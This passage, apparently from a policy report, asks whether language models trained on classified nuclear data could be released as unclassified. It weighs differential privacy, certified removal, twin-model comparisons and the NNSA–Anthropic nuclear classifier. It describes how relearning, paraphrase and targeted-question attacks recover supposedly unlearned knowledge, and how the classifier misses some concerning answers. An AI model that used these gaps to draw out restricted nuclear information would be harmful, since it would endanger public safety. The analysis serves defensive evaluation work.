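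The table shows the partition's low compute but not its main drawback, which is that each of the 20 models would have trained on only a twentieth of the data. If results from much smaller models carry over, distillation would take 60 to 80 per cent of the compute of a full training run, or roughly 9,500 to 12,600 processor-hours. It would produce the weaker evidence described above.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 277 times as much computing as training the small model, or 4.4 million processor-hours, which helps explain why *Unlearning in LLMs* calls retraining prohibitively expensive at that scale. Repeating only the final 50 billion tokens of the larger model's training would take about 14,600 processor-hours, less than training the small model once.

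A laboratory that had fine-tuned a commercial model could not repeat the full training because it would not have the developer's data. If its classified files had entered only at the end, it would need to repeat only the unclassified fine-tuning it had mixed with them. It could avoid even that if it had finished the unclassified fine-tuning first and saved a checkpoint before adding the classified files.

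## Differential privacy as a guarantee about training data

A laboratory that leaves its classified files out of training can use the training record, rather than tests of the finished model, to argue that the weights don't contain information from those files. Differential privacy (DP) supports a similar argument for a model that did train on the files. Engineers add enough random noise during training to prove a limit on how much any single record can have affected the weights. That limit is for a single record, but an important weapons fact usually appears in many records.

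### The definition

Let D be a set of training records and D′ the same set with one record missing. Because training involves chance, the definition compares probabilities. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of sets and every collection S of possible models,

P(A(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) in S) + δ

and the same inequality holds with D and D′ exchanged. In words, one record can't change the probability of any result by more than a factor of e^ε, apart from an allowance δ, which engineers keep tiny. If ε and δ are both zero, the record makes no difference at all. An ε of 0.1 allows a factor of 1.1, an ε of 2 a factor of 7.4, and an ε of 10 a factor of about 22,000.

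The limit also applies to anything anyone later computes from the weights, a property that *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) states as a "data processing inequality". Relearning attacks, compression and prompting methods that nobody has invented yet can't extract more about a record than ε and δ allow, unless the adversary has information about it from elsewhere. None of the approximate unlearning methods offers a comparable guarantee.

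### Clipping, noise and the privacy budget

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) introduced the standard way to train a neural network with this guarantee. The method, DP-SGD, modifies stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary training procedure.

The program draws a batch at random and computes the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss, separately for each example. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, the program shortens it to C:

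clipped gᵢ = gᵢ × min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖)

With C set at 1, an unusual passage that produced a gradient of length 8 would have it multiplied by 1/8. No example can now move the sum of the gradients by more than C. The program then adds noise to the sum and updates the weights:

θ(new) = θ(old) − (η/B) × (clipped g₁ + … + clipped g_B + σCz)

Here B is the batch size, z is a list of random numbers from a standard bell curve, and σ sets how much noise to add. The noise makes it hard to tell whether any particular example was in the batch.

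Each update still leaks a little. An accounting program adds up the leakage and converts it into an ε for the whole run, and engineers stop training when ε reaches the limit they chose, known as the privacy budget. In one calculation by Abadi and colleagues, with σ at 4, δ at 10⁻⁵ and 1 per cent of the data in each batch, ε was 1.26 after 100 passes through the data and 2.55 after 400. An older accounting method gave 9.34 and 24.22 for the same training. An ε is therefore a proven upper bound, and a better proof can lower it without any change to the model.

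### What an adversary could still find out

Suppose an adversary has the weights and wants to know whether a certain record was in the training data. A false alarm means deciding that the record was present when it was absent, and a miss is the opposite error. *Optimal Noise Adding Mechanisms for Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) shows that the definition rules out making both errors rare:

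e^ε × P(miss) + P(false alarm) ≥ 1 − δ

Exchanging the two datasets gives the mirror image:

P(miss) + e^ε × P(false alarm) ≥ 1 − δ

If ε is 2 and δ is negligible, an adversary who accepts a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent can detect a record that was in the training data at most 7.4 per cent of the time (e² × 1 per cent).

Differential privacy also limits what the weights can reveal about a report's contents, which would matter more to DOE than whether the report was in the training data. If the only secret in a report is a four-digit number, and an adversary without the weights would consider all 10,000 values equally likely, the chance of getting the right one from the weights is at most e²/10,000, or about 0.07 per cent.

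Both limits weaken quickly when the same secret appears in several records. Hiding k records together multiplies ε by k, so the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε), which grows exponentially with k.

| Records containing the secret | ε for the group | Highest detection rate at 1% false alarms | Highest chance of naming the four-digit number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4% | 0.07% |
| 2 | 4 | 54.6% | 0.5% |
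| 3 | 6 | 99.8% | 4% |
| 4 | 8 | 99.97% | 30% |
| 5 | 10 | over 99.99% | no useful limit |

These figures are ceilings, and the true risk may be far lower. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, point out that a single pair of ε and δ allows for accurate attacks that closer analysis rules out for most practical methods. They recommend reporting the guarantee as an equivalent amount of Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. If an ε of 2 with a δ of 10⁻¹⁰ came from one release with Gaussian noise, the detection limit would be about 2 per cent for one record and 9 per cent for three. For ten records it would still be more than 80 per cent, so the closer analysis helps with a fact that appears in a few reports but not with one that appears throughout the archive.

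A reported ε can also mislead because it depends on which δ the reporting party chooses. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) gives the example of a 2020 US census release with an ε of 19.61 and a δ of 10⁻¹⁰. Taken literally, that ε means that changing one record could change the probability of an output by a factor of more than 300 million. The census shows that a federal agency can adopt DP for an official release, but NIST, the US standards institute, says the field still lacks standards. A classification reviewer would have no agreed ε to apply.

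### Records, documents and facts

Engineers decide what counts as one record, and that choice determines what the guarantee covers. *We Need a Standard* (2025) collected the views of differential privacy experts, who considered this "unit of privacy" essential to any stated guarantee.

Suppose the unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, a convenient length for training. At four characters per token, a report of 300,000 characters fills about 73 sequences. An ε of 2 for each sequence becomes 146 for the report, which gives practically no protection. A laboratory could instead make the whole report the unit by clipping the combined gradient of the report's sequences. That would protect anything found in only one report. But the failure temperature of valve 417 might also appear in a quarterly summary and in the specification for a replacement, and the limit on detection for a fact in three documents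 is 99.8 per cent.

For DOE's purposes, the unit that differential privacy (DP) protects would have to be a fact. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, call this "secret-level" privacy. It is hard to provide because someone would have to find every passage that states, paraphrases or implies the secret, and DP is attractive because it normally spares engineers that judgement. In their example, a woman texts a friend about her divorce. Deleting all her messages does not remove the secret, because the friend has mentioned the divorce to someone else and asked the woman about custody of the children.

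Brown and colleagues also reject the idea that information becomes less sensitive as more people share it. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents, in secret for a year before publishing. Weapons laboratories are an even clearer case. A dimension that hundreds of cleared engineers use every week may appear in thousands of documents because it is important, and that repetition means DP protects it least.

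The laboratory could treat its whole classified archive as one record. The guarantee would then cover every secret in the archive, however often it recurred. It would also limit what else the model could learn from the archive, and with a small ε the model would be hard to distinguish from one trained without the archive.

Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train general models only on text intended for the public, and should fine-tune on private text only if the resulting model stays with the people the text belongs to. For a weapons laboratory, that would mean keeping the fine-tuned model on the classified network.

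### VaultGemma

The main practical test of DP on a language model is VaultGemma, which was the largest open model trained with DP from the start when Google released it in September 2025. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 1 billion parameters and a training set of 13 trillion tokens. Its guarantee applies to each 1,024-token sequence, with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The developers sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy of a repeated sequence separately. For a sequence that occurred seven times, the effective ε would be 14.

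To test for memorization, the team took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no exact or near matches, while every earlier Gemma model they tested produced some.

The loss of ability was large. The table gives scores on tests of answering easy school science questions (ARC-E), choosing a sensible continuation of a text (HellaSwag), understanding social situations (SIQA) and recalling facts (TriviaQA).

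| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| TriviaQA | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google says private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. VaultGemma's score on TriviaQA was only 28 per cent of Gemma 3's, the steepest drop in the table. Gemma 3 also benefited from a newer training recipe, so differential privacy may not account for the whole gap.

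The memorization result holds only for typical text. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested VaultGemma on about 14,500 passages that occur at least five times in The Pile. It completed 7.6 per cent of them exactly, compared with 10.9 per cent for Gemma 2 2B, which has a similar training recipe but no DP. The researchers could not see VaultGemma's training data, so they could not check how often each passage appeared in it. In one case, though, the model was given half of a SHA-1 hash and produced the other half, which it could not have guessed from any pattern in the characters. This does not breach the guarantee, because the effective ε for a passage with five copies is already 10.

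Larger models trained with DP from the start seem to be rare, if they exist at all. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) still used VaultGemma as its example of one in September 2026.

### Hiding a fact and learning it

A scientist using a model and an adversary attacking it have the same weights. If the adversary can't extract the failure temperature of valve 417 from them, neither can the scientist. In Google's announcement of VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) wrote that the model "essentially does not know" a fact that occurred in a single training sequence, but can generally supply one that occurred in many. DP therefore protects incidental details, such as a technician's name or a remark in one memo, but not the facts a laboratory would most want its model to learn, because the model can learn those only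 if they noticeably affect the weights.

Ramesh and colleagues measured how often a fact has to recur for a model to learn it. They trained GPT-2, a small model by current standards, on invented facts about the capitals of fictional places. Without DP, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At an ε of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. At an ε of 13 or less, the model learned none of the facts, even at 60 appearances per pass. DP guarantees almost nothing about a fact repeated that often, so the noise in this experiment hid far more than the proof guaranteed. A similar result would help a laboratory little, because its model would lack the knowledge and the laboratory still couldn't prove that the knowledge was gone.

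VaultGemma did reproduce some repeated text, probably because it had so much training data. Noise distorts each update less when the update averages over more examples, and VaultGemma's updates averaged over about 518,000 sequences. A 30-gigabyte weapons archive contains only about 7 million sequences. With batches of the same size, each update would use 7 per cent of the archive, and the privacy budget would run out after far fewer updates.

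Fine-tuning a larger model gave similar results. Ramesh and colleagues trained the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and had it write articles on AI topics that were new to it. They scored the output by the percentage of claims that an automated checker could support from the original article. The model scored 32.9 before fine-tuning and 37.7 after ordinary fine-tuning. With DP, it scored 33.8 at an ε of 16 and 31.6 at an ε of 8, so most or all of the gain disappeared. The differences are small, and the difference between ordinary fine-tuning and DP at an ε of 16 was not statistically significant, but human reviewers also found more unsupported claims in the DP model's articles. Where the DP model had failed to learn a fact, it wrote something false rather than leaving the fact out, which would be a serious fault in a tool for weapons engineers.

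An advocate of DP could reply that the released model doesn't need to contain any secrets. The laboratory might want it to have only general skills, such as handling the laboratory's abbreviations, and no single report is essential to those. VaultGemma partly supports this reply, since it learned everything it can do, including how to write English, under DP. Ramesh and colleagues also found that fine-tuning GPT-J with DP did not significantly disturb the model's existing knowledge. But neither experiment shows a model gaining a new skill from a small private archive, because VaultGemma was trained on more than 1,700 times as much text as the archive in this example, and the GPT-J result shows only that old knowledge survives.

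Differential privacy separates common information from rare information, but classification doesn't depend on how rare information is. A classified dimension that appears in 10,000 reports is as likely to survive the noise that differential privacy adds as an abbreviation that appears in the same reports. Some of the skills a model learns from classified data may also be classified.

DP may be more useful for training on the unclassified archive, because it protects isolated records such as a classified paragraph misfiled in one unclassified report. The laboratory would have to accept a weaker model to get this protection, even though the archive might contain no such mistake.

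### Certified removal

Some researchers have applied the same definition to unlearning. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, compare a model from which an algorithm has removed record x with a model trained without x. Removal is certified if, for every collection S of possible models,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(model after removing x is in S) / P(model trained without x is in S) ≤ e^ε

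Exact retraining satisfies this with an ε of zero. A model trained with differential privacy satisfies it without any removal step, because the record never had much influence on the model.

Guo and colleagues explain how altered weights can be very close to retrained ones and still reveal that a deleted record was used. In a simple model where each record sets one weight of its own, an algorithm might shrink the weight for x almost to zero. In a retrained model that weight would be exactly zero, so the small remainder would reveal that x had been in the training data.

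Their method works on linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. It estimates how far the record had pulled the weights and moves them back:

w(new) = w + H⁻¹Δ

Δ is the record's contribution to the slope of the loss, and H is a matrix describing the curvature of the loss on the remaining data. The estimate leaves a small error that could still reveal information, so the engineers must add a random term to the loss during the original training to mask the error. In a test on distinguishing handwritten 3s from 8s, removal took 0.04 seconds, compared with 15.6 seconds for retraining.

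The proof requires the loss to be convex, like a bowl with a single lowest point. Training with the record and training without it then each lead to a definite point, and mathematicians can bound the error in moving from one to the other. A language model's loss has many low points, and leaving out a record could send training toward a different one. Guo and colleagues state that their method does not support such models.

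The amount of computation would rule the method out anyway. H has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 6.9 billion parameters it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Inverting it takes on the order of the number of weights cubed, or 3 × 10²⁹ operations. The full retraining run estimated earlier takes about 2.3 × 10²² operations, so the laboratory could repeat it more than 10 million times with the same amount of computation.

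A laboratory could avoid both problems by leaving a public language model unchanged and training only a linear layer on top of it. Guo and colleagues did this with a classifier of film reviews. But a linear layer that sorts documents into categories can do much less than a model trained on the archive, and if the laboratory had to remove all the classified data, it could delete the layer. The method suits a company with a million users, a few of whom withdraw their data. In the proof, the bound on the error grows with at least the square of the number of records removed together, and a weapons laboratory would remove all its classified records at once.

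## Separating classified residue from what public literature supports

A capable model could output Restricted Data even if no classified document influenced it, because it may combine nuclear physics from public literature into a statement that DOE classifies. Retraining without the classified files shows that a model is free of their influence, but DOE's definition of declassification depends on whether the weights contain or reveal classified information, wherever it came from.

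A model can pass a test for the influence of classified training and fail a test for revealing secrets, or the reverse. Training on weapons reports might only improve a model's technical writing, in which case the model would show that influence but reveal no secret. A model might also reveal a secret after training only on public papers.

A classified figure in an altered model's answers may be residue of the classified training or may come from public text. It is Restricted Data in both cases, but the remedies differ. Further unlearning might remove residue. If any model trained on public text would give the same figure, unlearning has not failed, and the laboratory needs a decision from DOE about the information itself.

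### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, Lawrence Livermore set out to learn whether physicists without access to secrets could design a nuclear weapon. The laboratory gave the task to two recent PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that obtained some of the records. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists could use open publications and the laboratory's unclassified computing and technical support, but had to avoid classified information. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, because the managers feared that even a raised eyebrow might show the physicists they were on the right track.

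After about three person-years of work, they had a design ready for a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. James Frank, a veteran Livermore weapons designer, later told them it would have had a yield of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's.

Livermore had given the physicists Q clearances, which allow access to Restricted Data, because any weapon design they produced would legally be born classified. Afterward, everything about the experiment was classified except that it had used only unclassified sources and that it had succeeded. When DOE released part of the summary report in 1995, it withheld even the bibliography of published works. The works were public, but a reader could have learned which ones to trust from a list chosen by people who had succeeded. A model's answer can reveal the same kind of selection without naming any sources.

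The experiment is good evidence that able people can derive some Restricted Data from public sources, but weaker evidence about how much. Nobody built the device. According to Frank, the three physicists were in the top quartile of American PhDs in their field, and he doubted that just any three physicists would have managed it. They thought their fission design was credible without a test, but saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon without one. They also may not have been fully isolated from classified information, since an appendix to the report discusses "possible security leak[s]" that they noticed at the laboratory and in the open literature.

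An official who repeated the experiment with a language model instead of the physicists would face the same rule. If the model succeeded, its output would be Restricted Data, and the public might learn little more than that the experiment had worked.

### United States v. The Progressive

In 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article for *The Progressive* magazine on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine sent DOE a copy and asked it to check the technical accuracy. DOE's reviewers concluded that a significant portion was Secret Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued to stop publication. Goodale noted in *'Born Classified'* (1979) that, under its theory, the government did not have to show that anyone had leaked the information or ever classified it, only that the information met the definition in the Act and that the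 publisher had the knowledge the statute specified.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin granted a preliminary injunction against publication of Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. The defendants argued that any diligent person could find the material in public sources. The government replied that it could classify even public information once someone had combined it into something dangerous. Warren accepted that some of the material had appeared in scattered public sources, but he gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones. He thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid unproductive lines of research, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide.

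Warren also found that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb's operation that were not public. His ruling therefore leaves open whether a synthesis of wholly public facts can be Restricted Data. No higher court took up the question, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the government gave up after other newspapers published the information, and the magazine printed the article in November.

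Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, apply the case to language models. They see a "high chance" of liability under the Act even if a model synthesizes its nuclear answers from public sources. The case is weak support for that view because it produced only a preliminary ruling that no appeals court reviewed, and they acknowledge that the ruling is not binding. Their distinction between open and closed models is more useful. Published weights might be "born secret" if users could retrieve nuclear secrets from them, but for a closed model with effective filters, perhaps only the outputs would be. They also suggest that the classification might cover only the weights attributable to the nuclear information, an attractive option if anyone could identify those weights.

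### How DOE's rules treat public sources

Section 1045.65 of the Code of Federal Regulations prohibits anyone with access to Restricted Data from confirming the accuracy or classification of suspected Restricted Data in the open literature, or expanding on it. Confirming that a publication is accurate could do more damage than the publication itself.

This rule applies to people, but weights can reveal a secret already in print in the same way. Suppose public papers give three different values for a classified quantity, all equally plausible. A model trained on those papers might give each value a probability of a third. A model also trained on classified reports might strongly favour the right one. Its answer would contain no unpublished number, but it would give the reader up to log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information about which value is right. *RD/FRD Indicators* (U.S. Department of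 Energy, 2026), a booklet for document reviewers, similarly warns that an American expert's simple statement on whether a foreign design is viable could reveal American technology. A reviewer therefore can't clear a model's answer just because it has already been published.

According to the same section, the open literature may contain information that is still classified. If a cleared person incorporates potentially classified information from that literature into new matter, the matter needs a review. Training a model on text arguably incorporates that text, so a laboratory that retrained a model on public nuclear papers alone might still have to submit the weights for review.

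Under Section 1045.60, an unauthorized release does not automatically declassify information. A leaked figure that thousands of websites have copied has probably entered the training data of many commercial models. It remains Restricted Data in all of them until DOE decides otherwise, although one criterion for that decision is how widely the figure is known.

Section 1045.130(c) covers classification by association, which applies when two or more unclassified facts, combined in a specific way, form a classified statement. The 1997 DOE *Report of the Weaponization and Weapons Production and Military Use Working Group* describes a typical pattern, in which general knowledge of a material or process may be unclassified but the same knowledge applied to a particular weapon is classified. A language model can link that knowledge to the weapon in one sentence.

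Classification by compilation applies to a large number of often similar items whose selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value to justify classification. This describes a whole weights file better than a single answer. A model trained on every unclassified report a laboratory has written would owe much of its value to completeness. If no classification guide covered the case, the director of DOE's Office of Classification could decide that the compilation was Restricted Data. Matter classified this way never carries markings on its separate portions, because the secret lies in the compilation as a whole. For the same reason, an engineer applying unlearning to such a model would have no particular fact to remove.

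If a company's model and a laboratory's copy of it produced the same new sentence about weapon design, different classification procedures would apply. The sentence would be born classified on the laboratory's computers, but on the company's servers it would fall under section 1045.90, the rule for privately generated information. To classify it there, DOE would need the signature of the Secretary or Deputy Secretary, who cannot delegate the decision.

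The Secretary could hardly rule on each of a chatbot's answers, so any decision would probably have to cover a subject or a whole model. The required public notice need not reveal details, but if readers could use it to identify a model that people had already downloaded, they would learn that the model was worth searching.

The 1997 working group recommended abandoning the "born classified" presumption and making officials justify each classification, but the present rules keep it. The presumption was more workable when a limited number of cleared people produced new statements about weapons than it would be with software that can write thousands of pages a day.

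### Comparing a model with its twin

The most direct way to look for residue is to train a reference model, or twin, in the same way as the classified model but without the classified data. The tester puts the same questions to both and records the probability that each gives to the correct, classified answer. If p_A is the probability from the altered model and p_R the probability from the reference model, the difference in bits is

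log₂(p_A / p_R)

Here is an invented example with four classified answers:

| Classified answer | Reference model | Altered model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure temperature of valve 417, absent from public text | 2% | 16% | +3.0 bits |
| Value that public papers imply but do not state | 25% | 50% | +1.0 bit |
| Leaked figure found on many websites | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Value that unlearning suppressed too strongly | 10% | 0.1% | −6.6 bits |

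The altered model is eight times as likely as its twin to give the valve's failure temperature. Public text doesn't account for that excess, so it is probably residue. The twin already gives the value that public papers imply with a probability of one quarter, and classified training seems to have doubled that probability. Both models are equally likely to reveal the leaked figure, which therefore shows no residue, so a model could match its twin on every question and still not qualify as unclassified.

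The suppressed value is a different kind of trace. An ordinary model would give the right answer one time in ten, so if that answer almost never appears, an adversary can infer that someone worked to remove it. The suppression also distorts the mean difference over the four questions, which is −0.7 bits and could lead a careless tester to report that the altered model held less of the information than its twin. The tester has to examine each answer separately, and should repeat the comparison after running the same relearning attack on both models.

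### Noise, cost and a moving baseline

Two training runs on the same data can give different probabilities for the same answer, so one twin is not enough. With several twins that differ only in their random choices, the tester can ask how often chance alone would produce the result. If the classified training had made no difference, the altered model would be like one more twin. With n twins, the chance that it would give the correct answer a higher probability than all of them is

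1 / (n + 1)

With five twins, each question has a 17 per cent chance of a false alarm. Reducing that to 1 per cent takes 99 twins, and a test of 1,000 questions would still produce about ten false alarms. A stricter threshold would produce fewer, but it would also be more likely to miss a faint trace of a real secret.

The computing time needed depends on when the classified data entered training. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model in the earlier estimate, training 99 twins from scratch would take about 1.6 million processor-hours. If the laboratory had only fine-tuned a finished model on a 30-gigabyte archive, each twin would need about 7.5 billion tokens of further training, or about 220 processor-hours for one pass. The full set would take about 21,000 processor-hours, not much more than training the original model once. Computing time is therefore probably not the main obstacle for fine-tuned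 models of this size.

Choosing what to train the twin models on in place of the classified archive is harder. Without a substitute, they may fail a question because their training didn't cover the laboratory's abbreviations, and the tester will mistake ordinary vocabulary for a secret. Unclassified reports on neighbouring subjects could fill that gap, but they may imply some of the classified answers and so hide real residue.

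Unlearning makes the comparison even harder. The laboratory would have to apply the same unlearning to the twins to separate the side effects of unlearning from the effects of the classified training. Most unlearning methods use the classified forget set, so the twins' weights would also depend on classified data.

The test can find residue only on topics its designers thought to include, and its questions and results would probably be classified. Saying that public models give the right value for some quantity confirms the value, which section 1045.65 forbids cleared staff to do. An outside expert could therefore learn that a model had passed without seeing the evidence, much as historians know that the Nth Country design succeeded but cannot read the bibliography.

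The public baseline also changes over time. Suppose that in five years a new model trained on public text gives the valve's failure temperature a probability of 16 per cent, because public engineering data has improved or because the model reasons better. The altered model's excess over the new one would then be zero, even though the altered model's weights had not changed. Comparing the altered model with a twin trained on public text from the original date measures the influence of classified training. Comparing it with the best public model available at the time of release measures how much the weights would add to what an adversary already has. The second comparison is more relevant to harm, and DOE might reasonably consider it when deciding whether to declassify the information. Until DOE makes that decision, a smaller difference does not change the answer's classification status.

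The test also undermines the case for releasing the altered model. To run it, the laboratory has to build at least one twin that never trained on the classified data, and the twin's documented history is stronger evidence in favor of release. The altered model is worth releasing only if it does something useful and unclassified that the twin can't. If the laboratory already has a good twin, it is usually simpler to seek a review of that model instead.

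### Tracing an answer back to documents

Data attribution tries to do without the twin by estimating how much each training document contributed to an answer. The best-known tool for this is the influence function, which uses the same mathematics as the certified removal method of Guo and colleagues. The predicted rise in the loss on an answer, if the model had not trained on document d, is roughly

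g_answer · H⁻¹ g_d

where g_answer and g_d are the slopes of the loss on the answer and on the document, and H is the same curvature matrix as in that method. The formula first estimates how leaving out the document would have moved the weights, then how that movement would have changed the answer.

In the invented example, the altered model gives the valve's failure temperature a probability of 16 per cent, a loss of 1.83, and the twin gives it 2 per cent, a loss of 3.91. If attribution worked perfectly, the contributions of the classified documents would add up to the difference of 2.08, for example 1.2 from a failure report, 0.7 from a quarterly summary and 0.18 from a specification. The laboratory would find out which documents were responsible, which it cannot learn from the twin, and could then extend its forget set.

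This calculation underestimates the influence of repeated facts. If three reports all state the temperature, leaving out any one of them makes little difference because the model learns the figure from the other two. Each report might have an estimated influence of 0.05, for a sum of 0.15, even though leaving out all three would raise the loss by 2.08. A laboratory that took low scores as evidence of little residue would be most wrong about the facts its archive repeats most often.

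Attribution is just as hard when a model infers a secret from many documents that don't state it. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of separate distances between hidden cities and known ones, and it inferred the hidden cities' identities even though none of the distances named them. In such a case, an attribution method might assign a tiny score to each of thousands of documents, and a reviewer who read the highest-ranked ones would not find the secret in any of them.

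The formula also fits an altered model badly, because it assumes that training has settled at a low point of the loss, and unlearning deliberately moves the weights away from that point. H is far too large to compute exactly for a language model, so engineers would have to use approximations whose errors they could check only by retraining, which again requires the twin. Attribution may help cleared staff find documents they had overlooked, but a low score is not good evidence that an answer came from public text.

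### The NNSA and Anthropic classifier

A classifier that NNSA and DOE laboratories developed with Anthropic is a practical test of how far officials can describe a sensitive area without revealing its secrets. NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024, in an environment that Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) described as top secret. When Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, it explained that NNSA had given it a list of risk indicators after a year of this work. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the company's staff to use it. The staff turned the list into a program that labels conversations as concerning or benign.

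NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). NNSA checked the labels. The classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly.

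Those three figures imply that about 73 per cent of the prompts were concerning, but Anthropic says nuclear conversations of any kind are rare in real use. A set of 300 would have had only about 80 benign prompts, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent. When Anthropic ran the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, it flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East. A second program, which summarized several flagged conversations together, identified them as discussion of the news. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running.

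Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected in Gault's *Anthropic Has a Plan* (2025) that Anthropic's nuclear classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. She is right that a filter can't be shown to protect secrets that the model may not contain. But the Nth Country Experiment suggests that a model might produce secret information even without secret training data, and her objection would not apply to a model trained on Restricted Data.

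The classifier's main limitation for a declassification review is that it sorts conversations by apparent risk. Anthropic does not claim that the classifier can recognize Restricted Data. A program built from unclassified indicators cannot distinguish a correct classified dimension from a wrong one, so it would probably flag both or neither.

DOE uses its own unclassified indicators in the same limited way. Its booklet for document reviewers lists words and the contexts in which they matter. For example, "barrier" is a reason to refer a document about uranium enrichment, but not one about physical security. The booklet also warns that the list won't help anyone determine what is classified. Reviewers at other agencies send doubtful documents to DOE, which would rather receive many unnecessary referrals than have one inadvertent release.

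A laboratory could use a similar classifier to choose which of a model's answers reviewers with clearances should read first, but the laboratory could not safely treat the unflagged answers as unclassified. At the published detection rate, the classifier would miss 52 of every 1,000 concerning answers, and an answer that looked harmless alone could still form a classified association with another.

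## Certifying that a model lacks specific knowledge

To release a set of weights as unclassified, a DOE official would have to sign a statement that the file neither contains nor reveals classified information. A comparison with a twin model or a classifier's list of suspicious answers could support that statement, but both cover only the questions that testers asked, and the statement would have to hold for any question that someone might ask later.

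### What a certificate would have to say

Suppose testers certified, with 95 per cent confidence, that until 2046 someone who has the file, has read the public literature and spends up to a million dollars on computing would have at most a 1 per cent chance of recovering any fact protected by a particular classification guide. Every part of that claim would be hard to establish.

The knowledge is hard to specify because a classification guide covers whole subjects, including facts nobody has yet written down, while testers can only ask about facts they have thought of. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty with copyright. Deleting known pictures of Spiderman from an image model's training data removes too little, but deleting everything about comics, spiders and the colours red and blue removes far too much.

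The certificate must also specify what the adversary has access to. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, distinguish between an evaluator who sees only the released model's outputs, an auditor who also has the model from before unlearning, and an auditor who can inspect the weights of both. Someone who downloads the released weights fits none of these exactly, because they can inspect and retrain the released model but don't have the classified original.

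The 1 per cent is the risk that remains, and the 95 per cent is how sure the testers are that the risk is no higher. DOE's definition of classified matter includes no probability, so an official would have to decide how low a risk must be to count as none.

The expiry date would mean little, because DOE could withdraw the certificate in 2046 but could not recall the file.

Researchers have not agreed on tests that could support such a certificate. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) found no consensus on how to evaluate unlearning and considered evaluation arguably as hard as unlearning itself. In January 2026, the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* still described gaps in evaluation that the field had to close before it could mature.

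### What random questions can establish

The simplest test is to ask the model many questions and count the disclosures. If a randomly chosen question has probability p of producing one, the chance that n questions produce none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves open at 95 per cent confidence:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Questions asked, with no disclosure | Highest rate still compatible | Disclosures in a million questions at that rate |
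|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | about 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | about 1 |

A laboratory could ask a model 3,000 questions and see no disclosures, yet the model could still make 1,000 disclosures in a million queries. Anyone with the weights can run that many queries, although they might struggle to tell which answers are true.

The bound also applies only to questions drawn the same way as the test questions, but an adversary chooses questions deliberately. Suppose one question in ten million makes the model reveal the failure temperature of valve 417. A random test of 3,000 questions would miss it 99.97 per cent of the time. An adversary who knew the valve's number could ask that question first.

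Testers can get somewhat better evidence by calculating the exact probability that the model gives to the correct answer, as Cooper and colleagues did with passages from novels. The result then does not depend on which words the model happens to produce. Testers can also sample from a list of classified facts instead of a pool of questions. If the list has 10,000 facts and the model reveals none of a random 3,000, they can be 95 per cent confident that it would reveal no more than eight of the other 7,000. Testing all 10,000 would show whether the model reveals any of them, but only in response to the wording that the testers used.

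### Why failing to extract a fact is weak evidence

Dorna and colleagues cite work by Doshi and Stickland in which simple paraphrases of the questions raised the scores of "unlearned" models as much as tenfold. The relearning experiments showed that further training can bring back even more of the knowledge.

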